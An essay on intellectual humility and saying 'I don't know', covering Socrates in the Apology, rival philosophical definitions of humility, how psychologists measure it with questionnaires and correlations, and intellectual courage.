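# Intellectual Humility and Saying "I Don't Know" as Parts of Intelligence, and How They Are Measured

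## The idea of knowing what one does not know

Intellectual humility is, roughly, recognising the limits of one's knowledge and judgement and responding to them well. Its most visible act is saying "I don't know". Leah Hager Cohen's *I Don't Know* (2013) gives an example in which someone mentions a book as though everybody had read it, and two people in the conversation have never heard of it. One narrows her eyes and nods thoughtfully, while the other, a well-read colleague called Mary, says "I don't know that book". The philosophy paper *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) treats Mary's reply as typical humble behaviour. Both people are equally ignorant of the book, so the difference between them lies in how they handle their ignorance.

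### What Socrates claimed

The best-known ancient statement of the idea is in Plato's *Apology*, the speech that Socrates gives at his trial in Athens. His friend Chaerephon had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess had answered that no one was. Socrates did not think himself wise, so he went looking for a wiser man to prove the oracle wrong. He started by questioning a public figure with a reputation for wisdom, and decided that the man was not wise but thought he was. Socrates concluded that he was slightly wiser than this man, because "what I do not know I do not think I know either" (Fowler's translation, 1914).

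The popular version of Socrates' claim, "I know that I know nothing", appears nowhere in Plato in that form. It is a paradox, because anyone who knew it would know something. His claim in the *Apology* is consistent and can be stated as a conditional: for any statement *p*, if Socrates does not know *p*, then he does not believe that he knows *p*. This condition does not limit how much a person knows, so a physician with forty years of practice could meet it and a boy who had read one book could fail it.

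Elsewhere in the speech, Socrates tells the jury that he does not know what happens after death. He says that to fear death is to think one knows what one does not, since people fear it as if they were sure it was the greatest of evils. He then says that he does know "that it is evil and disgraceful to do wrong". Lesher (1987), in *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge*, finds nine claims to knowledge in the *Apology* alone. The list is a little generous, since one entry is about what the jury knows and two are statements by Socrates that he is not wise, but three are plain moral claims. Lesher also points out that Socrates nearly always limits his professions of ignorance to the topic at hand. The famous one concerns "the fine and the good", meaning moral excellence. In the passage that comes closest to a general confession, Socrates says he knows "practically nothing", and the Greek also includes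 the qualifier.

Socrates denies having moral knowledge in some passages of Plato and claims it in others. To explain this, Gregory Vlastos proposed in 1985 that Socrates uses "know" in two senses: a strong one that requires certainty, and a weaker one that requires only that a belief has stood up to cross-examination. Lesher thinks the weaker sense is unnecessary. People who distrust their garage say "I think the car is repaired" rather than inventing a weaker meaning of "repaired", and Socrates could likewise have said that he thought he knew, without claiming to know that he knew. Whoever is right about Plato, the dispute matters for measurement because whether "I don't know" is the right answer depends partly on how sure a person has to be before claiming to know, and two people with the same evidence can require different degrees of certainty.

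Socrates' search has one more useful episode. After the politicians and the poets he questioned the craftsmen, and they did know many fine things that he did not. Their failing was that each of them, being good at his trade, thought himself very wise in the most important other matters as well. So a person can have plenty of real knowledge and still misjudge where it stops. Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both their skill and their folly or neither, and chose neither. (One can disagree. Athens needed shoes.)

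His condition also covers only half of self-knowledge. Someone who knows the capital of Australia but thinks he is guessing does not violate it, and someone who never believed he knew anything would satisfy it perfectly. A full account must also count failing to recognize what one knows as an error.

### A trait, an ability and an act

Everyday definitions of humility tend to combine an ability, a trait and an act. Jarrett (2019), in *People with greater intellectual humility have superior general knowledge*, an article for the British Psychological Society, describes it as having "the insight and honesty to hold your hands up and say you're ignorant". Insight is the ability to tell what one knows from what one does not. Honesty of this sort is a trait, a lasting part of a person's character. Holding up one's hands is an act, done on a particular occasion. The three often go together, which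 is why the definition sounds natural, but each can occur without the others.

The nodder in Cohen's example has the ability, since she nods because she knows she has never heard of the book. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a man who correctly believes that his opinions on current affairs are wholly unjustified but still makes proclamations about economics and foreign policy, and turns hostile when anyone questions him. He has excellent insight into his own ignorance but no humility. In Plato's account, Socrates complains of similar people. When someone asks his accusers what he teaches, they have no answer, so they repeat the stock charges against all philosophers to avoid seeming at a loss.

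The act can also occur alone. A man twenty minutes into a telephone survey might answer "don't know" to everything because he wants to finish, even though he has opinions on half the questions and knows the answers to several others. He has not examined his knowledge and is not admitting ignorance. A quiz contestant who loses points for wrong answers might skillfully identify her shaky answers and pass on those questions, then later bluff her way through an argument about history. She has the ability and performs the act because the rules reward it, but she lacks the trait.

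People also often have the trait without performing the act. A humble chemistry teacher who spends the morning on material she has mastered may never say "I don't know", because nothing calls for it. It is less clear whether someone can be humble without the ability. An amateur historian might welcome correction, check her sources and readily admit mistakes, yet be wrong as often about the dates she is sure of as about the dates she doubts. Whitcomb and colleagues require a humble person to be aware of her limitations when the occasion calls for it. The historian may know that her memory for dates is bad, even though she cannot tell which dates she has wrong. That seems enough for the trait, but she would do badly on a test of the ability.

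These cases affect how one reads the research, because each kind of instrument measures something different. Questionnaires are mostly meant to measure the trait, while tasks in which people rate their confidence in each answer are meant to measure the ability. A count of "don't know" responses records the act but not the reason for it, so it would not distinguish the hungry man on the telephone from Socrates.

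### From philosophy to measurement

Mainly philosophers studied intellectual humility until the 2010s, when several groups of psychologists began, at about the same time, to define it and write questionnaires to measure it. By the early 2020s they had published about twenty measures. The John Templeton Foundation's *Intellectual Humility* describes the result as a collaboration between fields including psychology, education research and the theory of knowledge.

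Philosophers usually treat humility as an intellectual virtue, a quality of character that, like curiosity or open-mindedness, makes someone good at seeking and passing on the truth. A virtue is good by definition, and Whitcomb and colleagues add that the trait is a virtue only if the person also cares about knowledge and truth for their own sake. Someone who admits gaps in her knowledge because people like her for it has the trait but not the virtue. Psychologists mostly measure the trait and leave open whether it is good. A very high score on a questionnaire may therefore belong to someone who has too much of it and defers to everyone.

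Knowing what one does not know is part of metacognition, the ability to judge and steer one's own thinking. A student uses it when she senses that she has not understood a page and reads it again. Psychologists distinguish metacognition from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems (typically tested with puzzles about finding the next shape in a pattern), and from crystallised intelligence, the store of knowledge and learned skill that a vocabulary test draws on. Whether metacognition or humility should count as part of intelligence is disputed, but people with more crystallised intelligence have fewer occasions to say "I don't know" because they know more.

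Most research on intellectual humility relies on self-report scales, in which people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (Alfano et al., 2017) presents one of the better-known scales. In *Distinct Burnout Profiles in Physicians* (2026), doctors completed a Romanian translation of it, rating 22 statements such as "I appreciate being corrected when I am wrong" on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

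Researchers use the correlation coefficient, *r*, to measure how closely two scores are related. They express each person's two scores as distances above or below the group average, in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread), then multiply the two distances and average the products over everyone. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, negative if they tend to score low on the other, and zero if there is no straight-line relation. A correlation alone does not establish that one thing causes the other.

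Reliability is the consistency of a measure. A bathroom scale is unreliable if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it. Questionnaire reliability is usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people who agree with one statement become more likely to agree with the rest. Adding statements also raises it. The three parts of the Romanian version that the researchers used had alphas of about .73 to .76, which they considered acceptable. Poor reliability makes correlations look weaker than they are, because the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two qualities have a true correlation of .30 and their scales have reliabilities of .63 and .89, the observed correlation will be about .22.

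A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. No single number expresses it, so researchers gather evidence for it by predicting how the scores should relate to other things and checking. Alfano and colleagues did this with 980 people. They predicted, for instance, that the open-mindedness part of their scale would correlate with honesty as a personality trait, and that the part about willingness to take correction would correlate with resilience. The correlations were .35 and .41, and all their other predictions held. This is decent evidence, though the personality scores also came from questionnaires, and people who like to describe themselves favourably will do so on both.

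A tougher check is to compare people's answers with their behaviour. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, had people fill in a widely used humility questionnaire and also coded how humbly they behaved in a group discussion. Two of the questionnaire's four parts had high reliability, with alphas of .89, but the correlations of the four parts with the coded behaviour were .03, 0, −.07 and .05, all close to zero. High reliability did not guarantee that people's descriptions of themselves matched how they behaved in the discussion. The questionnaire may still have value, since one discussion is a small sample of anyone's conduct and the coding may have missed things.

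### How large is a correlation?

In this research, a correlation of *r* = .10 is considered small, .20 medium and .30 large. Older textbooks use .10, .30 and .50, which the statistician Jacob Cohen suggested largely on impression. Gignac and Szodorai (2016), in *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers*, compared Cohen's labels with 708 correlations, each averaged across earlier studies of how people differ from one another. A quarter of the correlations were below .11, half were below .19, and three quarters were below .29. Fewer than 3% reached .50. Bowes and Fazio (2024), in *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity*, a review that pools many studies, adopt the new labels because humility research is also about individual differences.

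Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, arrive at the same three labels and compare them with everyday correlations. Height and weight correlate at .44 among American adults. The correlation between being male and weighing more is .26, and the correlation between taking antihistamines and getting relief from a runny nose is .11. They also describe a way to convert *r* into numbers of people. Suppose that 100 people in a study admit a gap in their knowledge and 100 do not, and that half of all 200 pass some test. With a correlation of zero, 50 people in each group pass. With *r* = .20, 60 of those who admitted the gap pass and 40 of the others do, which is a real difference but a weak basis for predicting any one person's result.

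Funder and Ozer warn against the common habit of squaring *r* and reporting the "variance explained", which makes a correlation of .30 sound like only 9%. They illustrate the problem with a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever land heads. The dime's correlation with the winnings is exactly twice the nickel's, which is right because a dime is worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 80% for the dime and 20% for the nickel, as if the dime mattered four times as much.

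Not everyone accepts the labels. *Non-Cognitive Predictors* (2025), a review of what predicts achievement at school, treats everything up to .20 as small. The percentiles describe the effect sizes researchers usually find, not how important those effects are. They are probably too high, because journals prefer striking results, and Funder and Ozer expect published averages to overstate the true effects.

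## What intellectual humility is

The meaning of a correlation with humility depends on what the researcher counted as humility, and people who try to define it tend to produce long lists. The psychologist June Tangney's list, which Whitcomb and colleagues quote, includes an accurate view of one's abilities, a readiness to admit mistakes, openness to new ideas, little focus on oneself and an appreciation of the value of all things. Someone could easily have three of these and lack the other two. Whitcomb and colleagues suspect that such lists mix humility with its usual effects and with related traits, so they look for a single feature that would explain why the others so often accompany it.

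Philosophers test definitions of intellectual humility with counterexamples. They describe someone who fits the definition but is not humble, or someone humble whom the definition excludes. If readers agree about the case, the definition needs revision. The method relies on shared judgements about who is humble, so a case that half the readers reject is weak evidence against the definition.

### Having the right view of one's own beliefs

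In 2015 Peter Samuelson, Ian Church and colleagues proposed that intellectual humility is, roughly, holding each belief as firmly as it merits. An arrogant person keeps a belief whatever the evidence, and a servile person, who has the opposite failing, drops it at the first sign of disapproval. Whitcomb and colleagues call the proposal a non-starter because it covers all of good thinking, and humility is only a part of that. A juror who slept through the afternoon session may believe too firmly that the defendant is guilty because she missed evidence, not because she lacks humility.

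That complaint does not trouble Church (2016), who thinks humility may well be a very broad virtue. In *The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility*, he gives up firmness because of cases like that of Tim, a hypochondriac who cannot help believing that an aneurysm causes his headaches, although his doctors have scanned his head and traced the pain to tension in his neck. Tim's belief is as firm as any fanatic's, yet he does not seem arrogant, because he knows he has no good grounds for it. Church and Barrett's handbook chapter, *Intellectual Humility*, adds the case of a mother who admits that the evidence of her son's guilt is overwhelming but still cannot believe that he is a violent criminal.

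Cases like these suggest that humility has more to do with what people think of their beliefs than with how firmly they hold them. Hazlett (2012) had already taken this view in *Higher-Order Epistemic Attitudes and Intellectual Humility*. A higher-order epistemic attitude, in his sense, is a view about the standing of one's own belief, for example that it is reasonable or amounts to knowledge. He defines intellectual humility as the disposition to avoid improper attitudes of this sort and adopt proper ones, in the right way and in the right situations. People who overrate the standing of their beliefs are dogmatic, and people who underrate it are timid. The situation matters because correctly judging that one knows some simple sums does not show humility when nothing calls for that judgment.

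Hazlett's main case concerns Julia, who believes in God, and Maria, who does not. They have considered the same evidence, Julia regards Maria as her equal in judgement, and they still disagree after long discussion. The philosopher Richard Feldman argues that people in this position should suspend judgement about whether their own belief is reasonable, and that anyone who does so must also suspend the belief. Hazlett is willing to grant that Julia should stop calling her belief reasonable, but he thinks she can go on believing in God while admitting that she does not know whether she knows that God exists.

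Julia's case differs from that of someone who solves a logic puzzle and then hears from a reliable source that her coffee contained a drug that makes most people fail such puzzles. The puzzle solver has reason to think her answer is badly founded, and she should drop it. Julia has only lost her grounds for saying that her belief is well founded. In the fullest version of the story, the evidence does favour Julia, and Maria has misread it because of a prejudice, though Julia cannot tell. Hazlett concedes that Julia is in a bad position, but attributes this to misleading evidence.

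His definition is attractive because it allows people to be humble about their convictions without giving them up. It also makes humility very similar to the ability that confidence tasks measure, since both involve judging correctly how well founded one's answers are.

Hazlett's definition has trouble with a man who knows that his views on current affairs are unjustified but pronounces on everything anyway. His higher-order attitudes are proper, so the definition counts him as humble. Hazlett could reply that humility of mind differs from humility in conversation, and that only sincere people can be expected to have both or neither. The man would then be humble in mind but insincere in conversation. This position is consistent, but it allows a man to count as humble even if he bristles at everyone who questions him. Hazlett allows that his definition may be too narrow, and that humility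 may also require deferring to experts or reconsidering when an equal disagrees.

In Church's final version, humble people accurately track, consciously or not, how much "positive epistemic status" their beliefs have, or at least how much they could "non-culpably" suppose them to have. Church uses "positive epistemic status" as a neutral term for evidence, justification or whatever else turns a true belief into knowledge. "Non-culpably" is there to allow for cases like Aaron's. He buys a telephone because of its glowing reviews and has no way of knowing that the manufacturer's bots wrote many of them, so he overrates his evidence without being arrogant.

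The pundit also passes this test. Church considers the objection that his account leaves out how people treat one another, and he offers two replies. The modest one is that accurate tracking is necessary for humility but is not all of it. The bolder one is that humility may have no social side at all, since someone baffled by social rules, such as Sheldon Cooper in the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, can seem arrogant to everyone and still be humble. But Cooper does not know how he comes across, while the pundit knows he is bluffing, so only the modest reply accounts for the pundit.

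### A low opinion of oneself, or a low concern for rank

The Oxford English Dictionary defines humility more simply, as "having a lowly opinion of oneself". The philosopher Julia Driver argues that modesty, which she considers closely akin to humility, involves underestimating one's own worth to a limited extent, despite the evidence. Applied to the intellect, this means that humble people tend to underrate their intellectual strengths and accomplishments. This explains why "I am humble" sounds odd, because anyone who announces a strength is not underrating it.

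Whitcomb and colleagues think that humility neither requires underestimating one's strengths nor follows from it. A woman who knows her limitations, admits them and works on them seems humble even if she also judges her strengths correctly, while a man who underrates his strengths but turns hostile when criticised does not. The underestimation view also has the odd consequence that a woman who came to see her talents correctly would become less humble. They also argue against defining humility as an accurate opinion of one's strengths. Someone whose family belittled her successes throughout childhood may underrate herself for life, but she lacks proper pride rather than humility.

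Robert Roberts and Jay Wood define humility by the vices it opposes. Their 2007 book on the intellectual virtues lists fourteen, including snobbishness, domination and self-complacency, though they think vanity and arrogance are enough for a fair approximation. Vain people care too much about being well regarded, because of the importance it gives them. Arrogant people infer from their supposed superiority that they are entitled to things they are not. An intellectually humble person therefore has an unusually low concern for intellectual status and claims no unwarranted privileges, typically because she cares more about knowledge. The account fits Cohen's example of the unfamiliar book well, since the woman nodded only because she was afraid of looking ignorant.

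Whitcomb and colleagues answer with the example of Professor P, an extremely talented philosopher who knows he is talented and loves knowledge so much that he never thinks about status or entitlement. But when someone finds a mistake in his work, he tries to justify it, cover it up or explain it away. He therefore has low concern for status and entitlement but lacks humility. His motive is unclear, because someone who wanted only the truth would be glad to be rid of a bad argument, and people who cover up mistakes usually care how they look. Perhaps P cannot bear to think of himself as wrong, which would be a concern about himself but not about his status. The counterexample succeeds if that motive is psychologically possible.

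Their other case is a woman who handles her limitations well but cares about her status, because men dominate her profession, people without status get pushed aside, and her family depends on her. This case is weaker. In *Humility and Understanding*, a conference draft, Wood and Roberts (2017) distinguish status from self-importance, their term for the supposed superiority that vain and envious people want for themselves. People can seek status without vanity, for example to win an election or support a family. Wood and Roberts then raise the standard by defining perfect humility as a complete absence of concern for self-importance, and they doubt that any mere human being has achieved it.

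Church objects that a person can be too humble, which should be impossible if humility is merely the opposite of arrogance. He imagines Paul, a distinguished dermatologist who is indifferent to rank. Saul, a dim and envious medical student, tells Paul that a suspicious mole is nothing to worry about, and Paul treats this as the opinion of an equal. But Paul could care nothing for his rank or reputation and still recognize that he has expertise in judging moles and Saul does not.

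Church's better example puts Saul alone on a desert island, where he can no longer care what his peers think but still tells himself that all his dermatological judgements are right. One could reply that a vain man remains vain without an audience because he would care about its opinion if he had one. But Saul still seems capable of arrogance about his judgements even if he has never had an audience, so arrogance cannot be only a matter of rank.

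### Owning one's limitations

Whitcomb and colleagues define intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, mistakes such as forgetting an appointment, unreliable faculties such as a bad memory, missing skills, and flaws of intellectual character such as drawing hasty conclusions.

Attentiveness to one's own limitations is a mean between two extremes. Arrogant people are often oblivious to their limitations, while servile people think about little else. The ideally humble person thinks of a limitation when, and only when, the situation calls for it. A translator with weak German should remember that when someone hands her a German contract, but she doesn't need to think about it at dinner.

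Intellectual humility requires owning a limitation as well as noticing it, because people respond to what they notice in very different ways. Owning a limitation starts with believing that one has it and that its bad results come from it. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a newly promoted associate dean who recognises that he is terrible at calculating budgets but, after overspending drastically, blames his staff or the recession.

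A person who owns a limitation also admits it and acts accordingly. For example, a woman might privately accept that she is a poor judge of people's ages but never tell anyone, and insist that she is right whenever the subject comes up. If she were humble, she would admit it and listen to someone else. Owning a limitation also includes saying "I don't know," drawing conclusions more hesitantly, and looking for more information.

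Owning a limitation also requires caring about it. A university student with bad grades readily admits that he cannot construct an essay, follow elementary logic or do any mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. He agrees with every criticism his teachers make but thinks that none of it matters. He believes he has these limitations and admits them, but he does not own them because he does not take them seriously.

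The last part is how people feel about their limitations. People who own their limitations feel some dismay or regret but no hostility, and may be grateful to whoever noticed them. A prolific philosopher lacks this response if he repeatedly learns that his arguments are looser than they should be and laughs it off as a cute quirk. So does someone who feels threatened or angry when colleagues point out her mistakes, even kindly.

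The right response to a limitation varies with circumstances. A young person might try to overcome a weakness that an old and feeble person would do better to accept. People can own a limitation even if they are not at fault for it and cannot remove it.

Whitcomb and colleagues wanted to avoid lists, and although their four dispositions may look like one, they can answer that all four are responses to the same thing. That doesn't show that the four occur together in actual people, and the student with bad grades in their own example has two of them without the third. A researcher who adds the four into one score is assuming that such people are rare.

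They treat strengths in a parallel way. Proper pride is attending to one's strengths when the situation calls for it and owning them, which leaves two routes to arrogance and two to servility:

| | Too much attention and weight | The right amount | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's strengths | Arrogance | Proper pride | Servility |
| One's limitations | Servility | Humility | Arrogance |

A servile person may dwell on the gaps in her knowledge, blame them for whatever goes wrong and feel overwhelmed by them. She may also overlook her strengths. For example, a student may say little in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer, and credit her group's success to the other members.

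Humility is poor advice for people who already underrate their strengths. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2021) report in *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity* that the women in one research laboratory, on hearing that a colleague planned to study humility, said it was exactly what a white man needed more of. Humility seems the last thing oppressed people need, which is puzzling if it is a virtue. One possible answer is that people who underrate their strengths have too little pride, and that paying more attention to their limitations would only make this worse.

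### The greedy manager and the open mind

A person can have the trait described so far for bad reasons. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a greedy manager in a corporation that values humility. He needs his employees to rate him highly on it to get money and promotions, so he successfully cultivates all the right dispositions. He now has the trait of intellectual humility but not the virtue, because he does not own his limitations for the sake of knowledge. The same is true of a student who cultivates these dispositions purely for the sake of her grades.

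Roberts and Wood would not call the manager humble, because they define humility as including a love of knowledge. His motive may matter a great deal to a psychologist, even if the choice of word hardly does, since he could stop admitting his mistakes when the company drops the ratings. *Epistemic Virtues and Vices as Attitudes* (2022) raises the concern that some current scales capture the disposition to own limitations better than they capture virtuous humility, and suggests that definitions of humility should include the motivation to learn.

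Humble people characteristically care about their own limitations and admit them, while open-minded people care about alternative perspectives and consider them. Whitcomb and colleagues hold that either trait can occur without the other, though they often go together. For example, a woman arguing with a brother-in-law who thinks the Earth is flat might find that she cannot explain why the horizon looks level, say so, and go away to read about it. She has admitted a gap in her knowledge without ever considering that the Earth might be flat. A chairman of debates might give every side a generous hearing and sometimes change his mind, but never suspect that his memory for what people said is poor. He is open-minded but lacks humility about his memory.

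The difference affects measurement. If a humility questionnaire asks people how readily they change their opinions, the woman will score lower for keeping her correct belief about the Earth.

### What the account predicts

Whitcomb and colleagues list nineteen things that one could plausibly expect of intellectually humble people, and argue that their definition explains why each is plausible. They do not say that the predictions are true, and when they wrote they knew of no experiment that had confirmed or refuted them. Grouped by subject, the predictions are these:

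| Subject | More of | Less of |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcomings | Admitting limitations to oneself and others | Blaming others or explaining shortcomings away; taking more responsibility for successes than for failures |
| Answers and beliefs | Confidence that fits the evidence; a clear picture of what one knows and does not know; revising or doubting a cherished belief on learning of a reason against it | Pretending to know, or answering confidently whether or not one knows |
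| Goals and help | Seeking help; deferring to people who do not share the limitation | Setting unattainable intellectual goals |
| Feelings | Concern about one's mistakes and weaknesses | Anxiety and insecurity about one's limitations |
| Other people | Considering other ideas and listening to opponents; focus on others | Excessive comparison with others; disrespect for people one considers less able; focus on oneself |
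| Strengths | Estimating them accurately | Expecting praise for them; obsessing or boasting about them |

Some of these predictions nearly follow from the definition. Admitting a limitation is part of owning it, so if people who scored high on a humility test admitted fewer mistakes than others, we should conclude that the test was bad. Such findings are evidence about the test's construct validity and could not count against the definition.

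Other predictions could turn out false, and researchers can test them. They can ask people to estimate their scores on a reasoning test and compare the estimates with the results, have them rate their confidence in each answer, or see whether they blame the test when they do badly. The prediction about anxiety is perhaps the most interesting, because the opposite was also plausible. Humble people are expected to worry about their mistakes more than others do but feel less insecure about them. Whitcomb and colleagues reason that people who have admitted a weakness no longer have to hide it.

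Whitcomb and colleagues infer from their prediction about pretending to know that humble people will say "I don't know" a lot more often. A test of this would have to account for how much people know and for servility. When Whitcomb and colleagues explain why humble people should be more concerned about their mistakes, they assume that people who lack humility usually pay too little attention to their limitations. The prediction about "I don't know" seems to need the same assumption. A servile person who became humble would presumably say it less often, because she would discover that she knew some of the answers. In a group with as many servile people as arrogant ones, humble people would give a middling number of "I don't know" answers. The correlation between humility and these answers measures only straight-line relations, so it could be close to zero even if the account were entirely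 right.

The prediction that humble people focus less on themselves has prompted the objection that it seems perverse to define humility as attention to one's own limitations. Whitcomb and colleagues reply that this attentiveness is a disposition that is active only when something triggers it. A translator with weak German, for example, might think about that weakness only once in a week.

### Humble and arrogant at once

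On this account, humility concerns only limitations. Someone could therefore handle all his limitations properly and still brag constantly about being cleverer than everyone else, which would make him both humble and arrogant. Whitcomb and colleagues raise this problem themselves. One solution would be to widen humility to include strengths. Biola University's *The Scope of Humility* mentions thinkers who have done this, including Jeanine Grenberg, for whom humble people see themselves both as dependent and corrupt and as capable and dignified. Whitcomb and colleagues reject the idea because of the quiet student who thinks she has nothing to offer. If humility included properly appreciating one's strengths, she would not be humble enough, and she could become humbler by thinking more highly of herself.

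They prefer to appeal to what they call full internal rationality, in which all of a person's beliefs, desires and feelings fit together. Take a woman whose memory is better than about 95% of people's. This fact describes both her strength and her limitation, which is that roughly 5% of people have better memories. If she gives proper weight to the limitation, consistency requires her to do the same for the strength, so she will not be arrogant about her memory. On this view, it is unsurprising that people who are less than fully rational can be humble and arrogant at once.

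Church finds it a serious defect, since hardly anyone is fully rational. If a friend told you that Christopher was a kind and humble guy, and then warned you that he was an arrogant jerk, you would think that your friend had contradicted himself. You would not conclude that Christopher must be imperfectly rational. (Church grants that someone can be arrogant about basketball and humble about astrophysics. His objection concerns one subject at one time.)

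He adds that a person could also be both humble and servile, by owning her limitations and never thinking about her strengths. The appeal to rationality does not seem to help here. A rational woman may have to believe whatever follows from her other beliefs, but she is not irrational if she fails to think about it. Whitcomb and colleagues could say that her feelings and motives must fit together too, so that someone who regrets the 5% should be at least a little pleased about the 95%, but that is a demanding standard of rationality.

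Christopher sounds less contradictory when described without the two labels. Many people readily admit they were wrong and are also quick to tell you that they were the cleverest person in their year. The contradiction seems to come from using "humble" to judge the whole person. If so, the dispute is mostly about the word. A researcher who separately scores how people handle their limitations and their strengths will record the same facts about Christopher, whoever is right.

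Church and Barrett have a related worry that does affect the data. An ignorant man, Bruce, might think himself a great zoologist but happily admit that he knows nothing about early nineteenth-century British literature, because he doesn't care about it. Most arrogant people probably have a subject like this, and some are even proud of their ignorance because they think the subject is beneath them. A questionnaire that asks whether people admit to gaps in their knowledge will give Bruce credit for admitting his ignorance of literature, and would have to ask about zoology to detect his arrogance.

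### Respect for other people

The philosopher Maura Priest thinks humility is fundamentally a way of treating others, namely respecting their intellectual autonomy. People expect a humble person to listen, to respond generously to other people's ideas, and not to be dismissive or manipulative. In her example, it would sound wrong to call Toby a sweet, humble guy and then call him an asshole. If humility were only a stance towards one's own limitations, Toby could be both.

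Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, defends the limitations-owning account, which he wrote with three co-authors. He thinks that Toby mainly lacks respect, fairness and consideration, which are separate virtues, and that one should not build the same good quality into two virtues without a special reason. He also explains why owning one's limitations and treating others well tend to go together. People often show off or belittle others because they are uneasy about their own limitations, so those who have accepted theirs have less need to. Accepting one's limitations might even be a precondition for treating a disagreeable opponent well.

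This part of the reply is persuasive, and Baehr's own opening illustration supports it. In C. P. Snow's novel *The Search*, a crystallographer close to a breakthrough looks at a new photograph and sees a fainter speck behind each of the dots he expected. He tries one improbable assumption after another, then admits that he is wrong and must start again. Nothing in the scene depends on anyone else, so it is hard to believe that his humility consists in respect for other people.

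Baehr also argues that a person's limitations can involve other people. Suppose a student comes to a professor's office to challenge her arguments and struggles to express himself. He has a right to a fair hearing, which limits what the professor may justifiably say and do. Accepting this limit and listening patiently can be an act of humility as well as respect, and brushing him off may be a failure of both.

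This extension changes the meaning of "limitation". In the original account, limitations were bad or insufficiently good things about oneself, such as a poor memory. A professor's duty to hear a student out is not a defect in the professor. If duties count as limitations, then a scholar who deliberately plagiarises or invents data has also refused to accept a limit on her conduct, and humility starts to cover good intellectual behaviour in general. Whitcomb and colleagues, including Baehr, had dismissed the idea of humility as believing as one ought because it was too broad in the same way. The account seems safer without the extension.

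How psychologists settle this dispute affects what their results mean. If a humility scale includes statements about respecting others, people who score high on it will tend to be considerate almost by definition, so a finding that humble people get on better with their colleagues will partly reflect the choice of statements. Researchers would learn more from the same finding if the scale left respect out.

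### Can a humble person say so?

Saying "I am humble" seems to undermine itself in a way that saying "I am kind" does not. Whitcomb and colleagues respond partly by pointing out that the remark is often unobjectionable. A patient might say it to a therapist who has asked him to name his strengths, or an applicant to an employer who wants people with an accurate sense of their weaknesses. When it does sound odd, they suggest, this is because the speaker is claiming a strength that consists in owning weaknesses, which implies that she has them, and because listeners expect humble people not to draw attention to their strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues offer this explanation hesitantly, and admit that the underestimation view explains the oddness more elegantly.

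Hughes (2022), in *Demystifying Humility's Paradoxes*, doubts that a definition of humility needs to explain why "I am humble" sounds odd. The statement does not refute itself the way "there are no sentences" does by being a sentence. In Hughes's example, a doctoral student named Laura is looking for a humble supervisor. She has seen Professor Smith play down his achievements, and his colleagues call him humble. When she asks him whether he is humble, he says yes. It would be strange for her to discard all her other evidence because of that answer. If Hughes is right, the underestimation view loses its best argument. His example is also mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to measure humility by self-report, although it shows only that an honest "yes" is possible, and a braggart would give the same answer.

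### Disputes that change the measurement

Which of two people counts as humbler can depend on the definition. Suppose two people each get 70 out of 100 on a reasoning test, after one guessed she would get 60 and the other guessed 70. If humility is underestimation, the first is humbler. Whitcomb and colleagues predict that humble people's guesses will tend to be accurate, which favours the second. For Roberts and Wood, neither guess shows who is humbler, and the researcher should find out how much each person minds other people seeing the result.

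Whether humility is the opposite of arrogance or a mean between arrogance and servility matters even more. Church notes that some clinicians consider intellectual arrogance necessary for mental health, arguing that people who see themselves completely clearly are more prone to depression. He suspects that this kind of result comes from measuring humility as the absence of arrogance. Servile people are not arrogant, so they would score as very humble, and any depression among them would make humility look unhealthy. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring servility separately.

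Defining humility as a matter of belief calls for a different measure than defining it as owning one's limitations. The bluffing pundit would score higher than the amateur historian with the unreliable dates on a task that compared private confidence with accuracy, but lower in an observed conversation.

The psychologists Don Davis and Joshua Hook have complained that Church's definition may be impossible to measure. They call it a "goldilocks definition" because it requires several things to combine in just the right way. Church answers that real life is complicated, and that a definition chosen because it is easy to measure may miss the virtue. Both sides may be exaggerating the difficulty. Comparing people's confidence with their evidence is laborious, but psychologists know how to do something close to it. The obstacle is the word "non-culpably". If a trick question fools nearly everyone,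 a person who is 90% sure of the wrong answer has made an error of confidence, but her score won't show whether it was her fault.

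## Intellectual courage and the pressure to have an answer

The woman in Cohen's example nodded along when a book she didn't know came up because she was afraid of looking ignorant. Admitting a gap in one's knowledge can take courage as well as self-knowledge. It can also take courage to give an answer that nobody in the room wants to hear.

Baehr, in *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), defines intellectual courage as a disposition to persist in a belief or course of action that aims at truth, knowledge or understanding, despite an apparent threat to one's own well-being. The threat may be to one's body, career, friendships or reputation. Courage counts as intellectual because of its immediate aim, so a reporter who risks his life to expose a dictatorship has it even if he ultimately wants only a Pulitzer Prize. In that case his courage is a trait but not a virtue, like the greedy manager's humility.

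Baehr's account of intellectual courage includes suspending judgement and calling off an inquiry that has reached a dead end, although courage usually suggests holding on to something. One of his examples is Sandra Day O'Connor, who had the deciding vote in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court in 1989. Colleagues on both sides pressed her, and thousands of letters arrived, some with graphic photographs. She normally liked to get her opinions out quickly, but this time she waited until the last minute and then issued an opinion that satisfied neither side.

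### Real threats and imagined ones

Baehr's definition requires a person to recognise a risk, but the threat need not be real and the person need not feel afraid. A biologist who handles a venomous snake to study it may show courage even if, unknown to him, a genetic defect has made the snake harmless. A biologist who is so used to snakes that he no longer notices the danger does not show courage, even though the danger is real. The journalist Edward R. Murrow, who challenged Senator Joseph McCarthy, would still have been courageous if he had never felt afraid, provided he recognised the risk.

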